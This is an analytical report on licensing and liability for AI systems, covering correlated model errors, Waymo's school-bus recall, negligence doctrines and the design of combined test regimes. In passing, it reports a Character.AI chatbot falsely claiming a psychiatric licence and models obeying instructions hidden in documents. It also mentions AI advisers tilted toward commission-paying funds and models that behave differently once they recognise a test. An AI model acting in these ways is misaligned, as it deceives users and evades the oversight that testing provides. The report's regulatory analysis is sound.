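Suppose there are 10,000 cases, each with a 1% chance of an error. On average there will be 100 errors, whether 10,000 people take one case each or copies of one model take them all. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10, so the total will almost always be between 70 and 130. Now suppose instead that the errors all come from a single fault, with a 99% chance that no case goes wrong and a 1% chance that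 all 10,000 do. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 995.

In most real situations, errors are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two cases, the variance of the number of errors in n cases, each with error chance p, is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For 10,000 cases with a 1% error chance, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100.

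A shared fault, meaning a defect present in every copy of a system, widens the spread when the circumstances that trigger it occur together, as in an epidemic or a snowstorm, or after a software update. If instead patients arrive independently, and every copy mishandles a drug combination that 1% of them take, the total will still be close to 100. Even then, those patients get bad advice at every hospital that uses the model, and a second opinion from another copy won't help them.

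A pass mark limits the average number of errors, which is the same in both arrangements. If testers run 1,000 cases while an all-or-nothing fault is dormant, they will see no errors, so they have to vary the circumstances as well as add cases. A regulator could also limit the damage by capping how many patients depend on one model.

Insurers have a similar problem. If 10,000 policies each carry a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, the insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, $130 million in reserve is almost always enough, but if a single fault would trigger all of them, the insurer needs $10 billion. It may cap what it pays for any single cause, and then the regulator has to decide who compensates the remaining victims.

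Developers can also release a system in stages. If only 1% of users get it first, a fault that ruins every case ruins 100 cases instead of 10,000, provided the fault becomes apparent during the trial.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so hospitals may not restore independence by buying from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

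Random picking is a weak comparison, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and allowed for differences in question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But when all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, so this correction can hide a shared fault. For one of the leaderboards, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions were hard or the models shared a blind spot.

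For a patient who relies on AI to detect cancer, it matters how often every available model fails on the same case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this kind of shared failure with 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so a regulator who compares models two at a time may underestimate the risk. With so few failures, the true share could be from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

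Votes among models are worth less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine models φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. Across three sets of questions the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. People therefore share errors too, though apparently less. The comparison favours people, however, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people make could not count as one.

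A hospital that wants a second AI system to check the first should compare the cases that each one misses, because even a system from another company may make the same mistakes.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. On August 20, 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, released an update that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

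This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator. All 3,067 cars with the software had the defect. Waymo recorded the first known case on September 22, and its engineers found the cause in October. They updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. The recall followed on December 10, but no car had to visit a garage because Waymo, which owns them all, had already updated them.

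By then the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 violations. In one, according to a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district also reported five violations in November, after Waymo had said its software updates resolved the problem. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, and that Waymo refused. By late January 2026 the district's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

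One of the January violations happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove on, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars, and nobody was hit.

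The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings, because the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. A human assistant gave a wrong answer, but if the same software in every car lets one wrong answer override flashing lights and a stop sign, the fleet also has a shared fault.

On November 9, 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened a review of 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the 2025 update had fixed the defect. Reuters reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the fleet. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur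 Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

### Better or worse than human drivers

Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who wants self-driving cars to pass both a road test and an engineering review, says he thinks the cars did "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers. Austin had recorded 24 violations by a Waymo fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 for every 100 cars. It had also recorded more than 7,000 violations by human drivers in an area with about 700,000 residents, from which Koopman infers that roughly 1% of drivers offended.

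A robotaxi probably spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. If it meets three times as many stopped school buses, it is about four times as likely as a human driver to pass one illegally, but if it meets twelve times as many, it is equally likely to do so. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which neither Koopman nor Waymo's recall report gives.

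Koopman also argues that people learn faster than Waymo's software. He cites an Austin police official who said that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket. But if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket, nearly all ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they learned nothing from the first.

Koopman thinks a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in any specific situation. A reader of his follow-up article, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, objected that a car could be worse in a few rare situations and still save many lives overall. That is a good reason not to ban such a car, but a much weaker reason to keep driving it past schools at eight in the morning while a known fault remains. The company could avoid those streets at those hours and keep most of the benefit. Koopman's rule needs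 some limit on how narrowly to define a situation, because any driver, human or not, is below standard in some sufficiently narrow one.

### One repair for every copy

Copies also have an advantage, because one repair can reach all of them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend using a single algorithm for every decision of one kind, with hiring as their main example. They argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than on many interacting ones. They also point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than a variety of algorithms would. The point about jobs doesn't apply to medicine, where missing one patient's cancer doesn't cause a doctor to find another's.

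A company can send a repair to every copy of a system quickly. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, and nobody could retrain 3,067 taxi drivers that fast. But violations continued after the update, and the company had also introduced the fault through an update.

A staged release might not have caught the fault. Waymo knew of 12 related citations across its whole fleet over about seven weeks. A trial with 1% of the cars would have produced an average of about 0.12 citations in the same time, so it would most likely have produced none. Because the fault was rare, a tester would have had to look for it, for example by parking a school bus on a closed track and making the car wait.

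Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. On East Oltorf Street, five drivers made the same error during one stop of the bus, and some may have copied the car in front. A medical school that teaches the wrong dose produces hundreds of graduates who prescribe it, but graduates of other schools would prescribe the right dose, and many of the patients would eventually see one of those doctors.

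### What a licence would attach to

Waymo's cars committed 24 violations in Austin. If each of its 200 cars counts as a separate driver, most have a clean record. But if the software they share counts as the driver, it committed all 24, and a person with that record would probably have lost their licence.

A regulator could license the model, meaning everything a company sells under one name. That would be simple, but the license would also have covered Waymo's faulty August update, which didn't change the system's name. The cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to the document that opened NHTSA's investigation. Because all of those miles came before the update, Koopman doubts that they are much evidence about later software.

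Licensing each version solves this problem. Waymo's recall already goes by version, since it covers the software from the August 20 release up to the November 5 release. But a repair is also a new version, so if every version has to wait three months for approval, the cars keep the old fault for three months. A regulator could allow urgent repairs after a short set of tests and review them fully afterwards.

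A version can also be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. On January 12 the outcome depended on a remote assistant as well as the software. A language model may work well with one hospital's records and badly with another's. The third option is therefore to license a deployment, meaning a particular version, its operating limits (the approved places, conditions and tasks) and the people who support it. This gives the regulator the most information but also the most work, because a thousand hospitals using one model would need a thousand licences. The regulator could reduce the work by testing the version once and then checking only what differs between hospitals.

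Koopman suggests giving fleets something like the penalty points that human drivers collect. A fixed limit wouldn't work for a fleet. Suppose a driver loses their licence after three violations in a year, and one driver in a hundred commits a violation each year. A fleet of 3,000 cars that drive as well and as much as those drivers would commit about 30 violations a year and lose its licence by February. The limit would have to be a rate, such as violations per thousand encounters with a stopped bus.

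Suspending a version of an AI system stops every copy, while suspending a person's licence takes only one driver off the road. If most hospitals in a region use that version to read scans, they all lose it at once, and the delays could harm more patients than the fault would. If the previous version was safe, the developer can restore it. Restoring it may not have been enough in Waymo's case, because Education Week's count of nine violations in Atlanta starts in May 2025, before the August update.

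A regulator can instead restrict the conditions in which the cars may drive. Waymo has done this itself while working on other faults. According to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving because its software could take cars into closed construction zones, and it tightened its weather limits because cars could drive into standing water. NHTSA says every affected car had the interim weather update by April 20, 2026. Koopman wanted similar limits around school buses, and notes that Austin's school district has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016.

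When the district asked for such a limit, the decision was Waymo's. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. Under a licence with operating limits, the regulator could have removed school hours from the approved conditions. For an AI system in a hospital, the regulator could also require the hospital to keep enough radiologists, or a second system that misses different cases, to continue the work during a suspension.

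## Rules of conduct: duty of care, honesty and fitness to practise

Operating limits settle where and when a system may work, but not how it must treat the people it serves. Suppose a financial adviser knows that a fund charging 0.2% a year would suit her client best, but a fund charging 1.5% pays her a commission. She recommends the second fund and tells him that nothing cheaper would suit him. On savings of $100,000, the lie costs him about $1,300 in the first year. She would pass any exam on funds and fees, and her knowledge makes the lie more convincing. Her profession can act against her only because it has a conduct standard as well as a competence standard.

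An AI adviser can fail in the same way. If the company that runs it earns more from the expensive fund, its training or instructions may tilt its recommendations towards that fund, even if it ranks the two correctly in an exam. A tester can check for this by giving the system pairs of cases that differ only in which fund pays the commission.

### What needs a mind and what doesn't

Many rules of conduct concern only behaviour. An adviser who gives a client's file to a stranger has broken a confidence, whatever she was thinking. If she signs a contract the client never authorised, she has exceeded her authority. A regulator can apply both rules to an AI agent by reading a record of what it sent and signed.

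Rules about honesty and good faith usually refer to a state of mind. A lie is normally a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. People disagree about whether a language model believes or intends anything. A regulator can avoid that dispute by banning false statements on matters clients rely on, such as fees and qualifications. This is stricter than a ban on lying because it also covers honest mistakes.

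It also ignores what intent reveals about people. Someone who lied is more likely to mislead the next client than someone who misread a table. Testers can learn much the same thing about software by repeating a test. Suppose an AI adviser misstates fees in 100 of 10,000 test conversations. Random errors would make the fees look too low about half the time. If 90 of the 100 errors do so, and all 90 concern the company's own funds, the regulator has strong evidence of bias without having to decide whether anything intended it.

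Some rules depend on punishment, but computers have no property rights, as Abbott (2018) points out in *The Reasonable Computer*, so a person or a company has to pay any fine or damages.

### The haystack and the learner driver

English courts have long judged carelessness without asking whether the defendant was capable of doing better. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man had stacked hay near the edge of his land. Decaying hay heats up and can catch fire, and he received several warnings over five weeks that his stack was dangerous. He said "he would chance it". The hay ignited, and the fire burned down two of his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgment and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The judges rejected this and asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, because a standard based on each person's judgment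 would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

This is the objective standard in negligence, the area of law that deals with harm caused by carelessness. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal applied it to a learner driver. After checking the insurance, Mr Nettleship agreed to teach a friend's wife, Mrs Weston, to drive. She crashed into a lamp-post and injured him. She argued that he had known how little skill she had, but the court held her to the standard of a competent, qualified driver. Lord Denning, one of the three judges, accepted that she was not morally at fault, but she was insured, and he thought the insurance fund could bear the loss better than the injured man. Lord Justice Salmon disagreed about the standard. As LawTeacher explains, he thought a learner doesn't owe her instructor an experienced driver's skill, because the instructor knows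 she lacks it.

These cases support the claim that a court can judge a machine's conduct without finding intent. They also bear on disclaimers, because Denning held that a person doesn't lose a claim just by knowing about a risk, and that Nettleship would have had to agree to waive his. A notice that an AI system can make mistakes warns users of a risk, but that alone wouldn't meet Denning's test.

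The analogy is imperfect, however. Menlove could have taken down his haystack when people warned him, but only a developer or operator can act on a judgment about an AI system. The objective standard also requires judges and jurors to picture an ordinary person in the defendant's place. They can do this for a car at a junction, but it is much harder for a system that reads 3,000 contracts in an hour, because no lawyer has ever had to decide how carefully to read at that speed.

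The law on road accidents had weakened the link between fault and blame long before driverless cars. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes an Australian law reform commission, which wrote in 1984 that the fault requirement had lost much of its original meaning in motor accidents.

### Rival rules for machines that cause harm

Abbott notes that under American law, the victim of an accident caused by a person normally has to prove carelessness. When a computer causes the same accident, its supplier is probably liable even if nobody was careless. Suppose a city's human taxi drivers injure 100 people a year, 70 of them through carelessness, and driverless taxis would injure only 80. The human drivers' insurers pay 70 victims, while the makers of the safer taxis would have to pay all 80. To remove this penalty, Abbott would hold a supplier liable only when its software acted carelessly,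 provided the supplier had proved the software safer on average than a person. The court would look at what the software did and ignore its design.

Victims could lose from this change. If 70% of the driverless taxis' accidents counted as careless, 24 of the 80 injured people would get no compensation. Abbott replies that most people would rather avoid an injury than have better odds of compensation for one. That is a good reply if the lighter rule brings safer taxis into use sooner. The rule also requires suppliers to prove that their software is safer, which may take more driving than a new fleet can do.

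Abbott also wants courts to judge people by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use. Abbott relies on *Vaughan v Menlove* and on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that a man born "hasty and awkward" troubles his neighbours as much as a negligent one does. Courts today generally don't excuse drivers for slow reflexes. But Abbott's rule would eventually go beyond the standard in *Menlove*, which most people can meet, and demand more than anyone can manage. Abbott accepts that it would make people liable for nearly all the harm they cause, however hard they tried to avoid it. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, objects to such overhauls in general, calling them "ahistorical" and unnecessary for protecting accident victims.

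*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) compares an AI system to an agent who acts on someone's behalf and creates risks, but has no intentions. The people and companies that design, train and use the system are responsible for it. A court can presume that the system intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or measure its conduct against a standard such as reasonable care. In general, replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lighten anyone's duty. A company whose software does a trustee's work would owe its clients the same high level of care as a human trustee.

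Ayres and Balkin's approach is sometimes stricter on machines than on people. In the United States, someone who defames a public figure is liable only if she knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A stricter rule might frighten people out of speaking about public affairs. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a politician, they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training material, filtering the output, and testing and updating the system. The designers should also warn users, but a warning wouldn't excuse a careless design.

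A company that fears having to pay for careless falsehoods may still stop its chatbot from discussing any allegations against politicians, including true ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse a malicious speaker just because listeners might want to hear the speech. This doesn't fully answer the worry, because the lenient rule for human speakers also lets listeners hear true allegations that a stricter rule might have suppressed.

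In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) question whether AI agents lack intentions in the sense that matters to the law. They cite experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they keep this separate from whether an AI system is a legal person, so developers, deployers or users could still be responsible. Ayres and Balkin limited their claim to the AI systems of the time. Their method doesn't depend on that claim, because a court can presume an intention whether or not one exists.

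In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), law professor William Widen and Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo over school buses, propose a "computer driver", a legal fiction that courts could find negligent. It would be negligent if it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman argues that the standard is the reasonable driver rather than the average one, and that the manufacturer should be responsible. On this test, a car that drives past a stopped school bus is careless even if its fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers. The proposed law would also protect a person from blame during part of the handover when the car returns control to them, so someone who has just looked up from a book wouldn't be blamed for a crash a moment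 later.

Widen and Koopman's *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) gives a further reason for the fiction, which is that it avoids disputes over whether driving software counts as equipment or as a driver. If the software counted only as equipment, responsibility for the liability rules could shift from the states to the federal government.

*Just Strict Liability* argues that a machine can't supply the care people owe one another. It holds that someone who hands a task to a machine that can't perceive or act like a person has already failed to give that care, even if the decision was reasonable, and should compensate anyone the machine harms. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, by contrast, a cyclist hit by a self-driving car would get nothing if an attentive human driver would have hit her too. But a rule about who pays doesn't determine how the car should drive. A regulator could make manufacturers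 pay for every injury and still use the computer-driver test to decide which cars to take off the road.

Product liability is about the design instead of the act. Under the American rules that Ayres and Balkin cite, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. Courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. A supplier with a good design may therefore already escape liability, which weakens Abbott's claim that present law penalises safer machines.

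Proving a design defect can be expensive. If a driverless car turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg, video may be enough to show that an attentive driver would have waited. To show that the software's design was defective, her lawyer may need experts and access to the company's records, which could cost more than the claim is worth. Koopman thinks that using product liability for everyday crashes would probably overwhelm the courts. But a design case can do more than compensate one cyclist. If the court finds that the software misjudges bicycles, the manufacturer has a reason to repair every car that uses it.

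| Approach | What the court would ask about the cyclist's injury | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Is the software safer on average than a person and, if so, was this turn careless? | The supplier |
| Ayres and Balkin | Did the people behind the software take reasonable care to reduce its risks? | The people and companies that design, train or use it |
| Widen and Koopman | Would an attentive, unimpaired driver have made this turn? | The manufacturer |
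| Product liability | Was the software's design defective, or were the warnings inadequate? | The manufacturer and others in the supply chain |

American lawmakers haven't settled on one approach. The Utah Legislature's bill *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026) would amend the product liability rules for automated driving. Bills in Missouri would cover both defects and negligent operation. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* calls such special treatment unnecessary and premature. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose work Robinette summarises, would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting.

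### The robot lawyer and the chatbot psychiatrist

Regulators have already acted against companies that marketed software as a professional. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether its software performed at the level of a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

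The FTC made the order final in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer without enough evidence. The order enforces a rule of honesty, and the human-equivalent standard applies only because the company compared its service to a lawyer in its advertising. A competitor that sold the same documents without that comparison wouldn't have made the claim the FTC challenged.

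Pennsylvania has used its medical licensing law in a complaint about a chatbot. In 2026 a state investigator opened an account on Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. He chose "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he said he felt sad and empty, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It then said it held a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

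The state sued the company behind the service, Character Technologies, on May 1, 2026. The state doesn't have to prove that the chatbot meant to deceive anyone, and the law lets it seek an injunction without showing injury to anyone. The Shapiro Administration, which announced the suit, reads the law as covering any "individual or entity" that poses as a licensed medical professional. The court would still have to decide whether a company practises medicine when it lets a character on its service claim a licence. The state asked for a preliminary injunction, but no ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

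A New York bill would ban chatbots from giving advice while impersonating licensed professionals. *To protect consumers, regulate AI chatbots*, from Politics at NYU, supports the bill but says that few people are likely to mistake a chatbot for a doctor, and that doctors and lawyers who use AI without checking it are a greater concern. However, a user can know that the chatbot Emilie is software and still believe that a medical board has approved it.

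If a chatbot gives bad advice without claiming any qualification, its victims may have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man's allegation that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

### What takes the place of conscience

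A regulator can't rely on conscience or professional discipline to govern software, so it has to put duties on the companies that develop and deploy it. An opinion piece summarised in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* lists accuracy testing, disclosure of limitations, human oversight, checks for conflicts of interest, record-keeping and liability for foreseeable harm. Each company should have the duties it can carry out. The developer is better placed to test the model, while a bank that deploys it knows which funds pay the bank a commission and so can check for conflicts of interest.

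A disciplinary panel can question a doctor about what she saw and why she acted, but a model's later account of its own decision may be wrong, so records have to replace that part of the hearing. The deployer has to log what the system received, which version was running, what it answered and what actions it took. The company shouldn't have sole control of the log. After a fatal crash in 2019 involving its driver-assistance system, Tesla insisted for years that it didn't have key data, which an independent expert eventually recovered.

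Tests of behaviour can partly replace a character check. Testers could ask a medical chatbot in 1,000 different conversations whether it has a licence, including some in which the user begs for reassurance or has told it to play a doctor. They could also offer an AI agent a quicker way to finish a task that would exceed its authority, and count how often the agent takes it. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the laws that bind people, and testers can check agents against those laws or against the behaviour rules that some developers publish. These tests are less reliable when a model recognises them, so regulators also need to check logs from real work.

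For an AI system, withdrawing approval takes the place of striking a practitioner off the register. It protects the public in the same way, and the loss of income gives the company a reason to be careful. It can't make the software feel blamed, but a regulator can separately penalise a company that hid a fault. After the same error, a company that reports its system's failures promptly may deserve to keep an approval that a secretive company would lose.

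### Who should hold the licence

The piece summarised by CLEAR argues that regulators should hold organisations responsible instead of licensing algorithms. This is compatible with approving one version of a system for one set of conditions. An airline needs permission to operate as well as approval for its aircraft, and approving an aircraft does not make it responsible for a crash. Similarly, a hospital group or software company could hold a licence that names the approved version of a system and its operating limits.

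This view has a long history. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on the non-human persons that the law has recognised since Roman times, including corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act without such an officeholder, and licensing the agent wouldn't provide one. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs, but Workman (2026) notes in *Automating Licensed Professions* that it doesn't settle what happens when the AI is wrong.

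Organisations are imperfect licence-holders too, because responsibility can be so spread out that no individual seems to be at fault. Law360's *Pa. Justices Urged To Toss $207M UPenn Med Mal Verdict* reports a challenge to a malpractice verdict on the ground that no individual hospital employee was found negligent. With AI, there may be no careless employee. A licence should therefore impose duties on the organisation itself, such as testing each update, so that a regulator can act on a missed test without tracing the error to one person. It could also require a named officer with the power to stop the system, and insurance in case the company goes bankrupt.

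Someone can also download a model and run it on a home computer, with no company operating it. If she uses it to advise paying clients, she is the deployer and would need the licence. If she only asks it about her own rash, she has no client to protect, so a professional licence would be inappropriate and any duties would have to fall on whoever released the model.

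## Requiring both: how a parallel regime works and what is said against it

A regulator has to decide whether an AI system is good enough to be licensed, no matter who holds the licence. If it uses both human-equivalent standards and AI-specific tests, it needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the tests.

### Ways to combine two assessments

The strictest rule requires a system to pass both the human assessment and the AI-specific one. Exam researchers call this conjunctive scoring. Under this rule, a medical chatbot that scores 95% on a licensing exam but obeys instructions hidden in patients' documents would not get a licence.

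A regulator can also give the second test only to systems that pass the first. If taking one test doesn't affect the result of the other, the order doesn't change which systems pass both, and starting with the less expensive test saves money. Safety can also determine the order. Some proposals for clinical AI put an exam before supervised practice so that patients aren't exposed to the weakest systems.

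Under compensatory scoring, strength in one part offsets weakness in another. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that teachers in healthcare often believe strongly that students should have to pass every paper, but also cites evidence that a combined score tends to be more reliable. A combined score rests on more questions, so luck matters less, but it can hide a serious weakness. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular benchmark for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model could gain 10 percentage points in law, lose 50 in chemistry, and still raise its average across the two subjects. Compensation makes even less sense for a security fault, because a correct diagnosis doesn't undo the leak of a patient's records.

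Finally, a regulator can set the required level by human performance and use only AI-specific tests to check whether a system meets it. The British and UN rules for self-driving cars come closest to this form. It is hard to decide how to apply a human level to failures that people hardly ever have. Suppose competent financial advisers cause serious losses to 20 of every 10,000 clients. An AI adviser does so to 12 through ordinary mistakes and to 5 by obeying instructions hidden in documents. Its total of 17 meets the human level, but the system fails if the regulator applies the level to each kind of failure separately, because human advisers almost never obey such instructions. Under an overall limit, three fewer clients in every 10,000 would suffer serious losses than with human advisers. But the 5 could become 50 once attackers learn what works, so a regulator that uses an overall limit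 would have to keep checking that number.

### The case for requiring both

The argument for a parallel regime has three premises:

1. Human standards set a level of performance that society has reason to accept.
2. Exams written for people miss some of the ways AI systems fail.
3. AI-specific tests can find those failures, but don't determine how many are acceptable.
4. Therefore neither human standards nor AI-specific tests can replace the other.

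The second premise has the best evidence. For example, all 13 leading models in the 2026 hacking competition obeyed some hidden instructions, and no medical or legal exam checks for that. The first premise is weaker, since people may tolerate human error rates only because they have no alternative.

The third premise is true of any test. A regulator who learns that attacks succeed 0.5% of the time still has to decide whether to allow 1% or 0.1%. But the regulator could base that limit on the best system on sale, or set a maximum rate of harm directly, instead of using human performance. The third premise therefore shows only that AI-specific tests need some standard, and the case for a human standard has to rest on the first premise.

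The argument also conflates standards with exams. It supports holding AI systems to a human standard and giving them AI-specific tests, but it doesn't justify making them take a human exam. That exam is worth requiring only if it would identify unfit systems that pass the AI-specific tests.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for a licence and 800 of them are fit for the work. Of the other 200, 120 are incompetent in ordinary ways, such as not knowing the right doses, and 80 have AI-specific faults. The human exam catches 90% of the incompetent systems and 10% of those with AI-specific faults. The AI-specific test catches 20% of the incompetent systems and 80% of those with AI-specific faults.

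The human exam alone passes 12 incompetent systems and 72 with AI-specific faults, or 84 unfit systems. The AI-specific test alone passes 96 and 16, or 112. If a system has to pass both, the number of unfit systems that get through is

120 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 9.6 + 14.4 = 24.

The tests also wrongly fail some fit systems. If the human exam fails 5% of fit systems and the AI-specific test fails 10%, requiring both rejects 800 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 116 fit systems.

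| Rule | Unfit systems approved, of 200 | Fit systems rejected, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Human exam only | 84 | 40 |
| AI-specific test only | 112 | 80 |
| Must pass both | 24 | 116 |
| Must pass either one | 172 | 4 |
| Must pass two different human exams | 66 | 78 |
| Must pass both, with three attempts at each | 71 | 1 |

Used alone, the AI-specific test passes more unfit systems than the human exam does. But adding it to the human exam leaves only 24 unfit systems on the market, whereas adding a second human exam of the same quality would leave 66, because both human exams would miss most of the AI-specific faults.

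The last row of the table shows the results if companies may resubmit a failed system unchanged and its chance of passing is the same on each attempt, regardless of earlier results. Almost every fit system eventually passes, but so do 71 unfit ones. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, found a similar problem with three exams that medical students at Heidelberg University all had to pass. They estimated that 17% of the students who lacked the required knowledge would pass all three at the first attempt. With two resits allowed for each exam, more than half of these students would eventually pass all three, even if they learned nothing between attempts. Students at least have a reason to study before a resit. A regulator can give companies a similar reason to improve a failed system by accepting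 it again only after a documented repair and testing it with new questions.

### When the tests miss the same systems

The figure of 24 assumes independence, meaning that among systems with the same kind of defect, those that pass the human exam are no more likely than the others to pass the AI-specific test. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests' results are related.

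In the example, the assumption makes little difference. At worst, all 12 incompetent systems that the exam misses pass the AI-specific test, and all 16 faulty systems that the AI-specific test misses pass the exam, so 28 unfit systems pass both instead of 24. The difference is small because each test catches few of the defects that the other is meant to find. Dependence is more damaging when a regulator counts on two tests to catch the same fault. If two tests each catch 80% of the 80 faulty systems, about 3 systems pass both when the tests are independent, and 16 do when both tests miss the same ones.

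A bowel cancer test shows how wrong the assumption of independence can be. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, used the records of patients in Oxford who had taken the same stool test twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers. The second missed the same cancer, so referring everyone with at least one positive result would still have detected only 90%, rather than the 99% expected if the tests were independent. The false alarms also overlapped, so fewer patients without cancer had at least one (177 of 1,299, compared with about 245 under independence). Ten cancers are too few to measure a detection rate precisely, and repeating the same test is the arrangement most likely to miss the same cancers twice.

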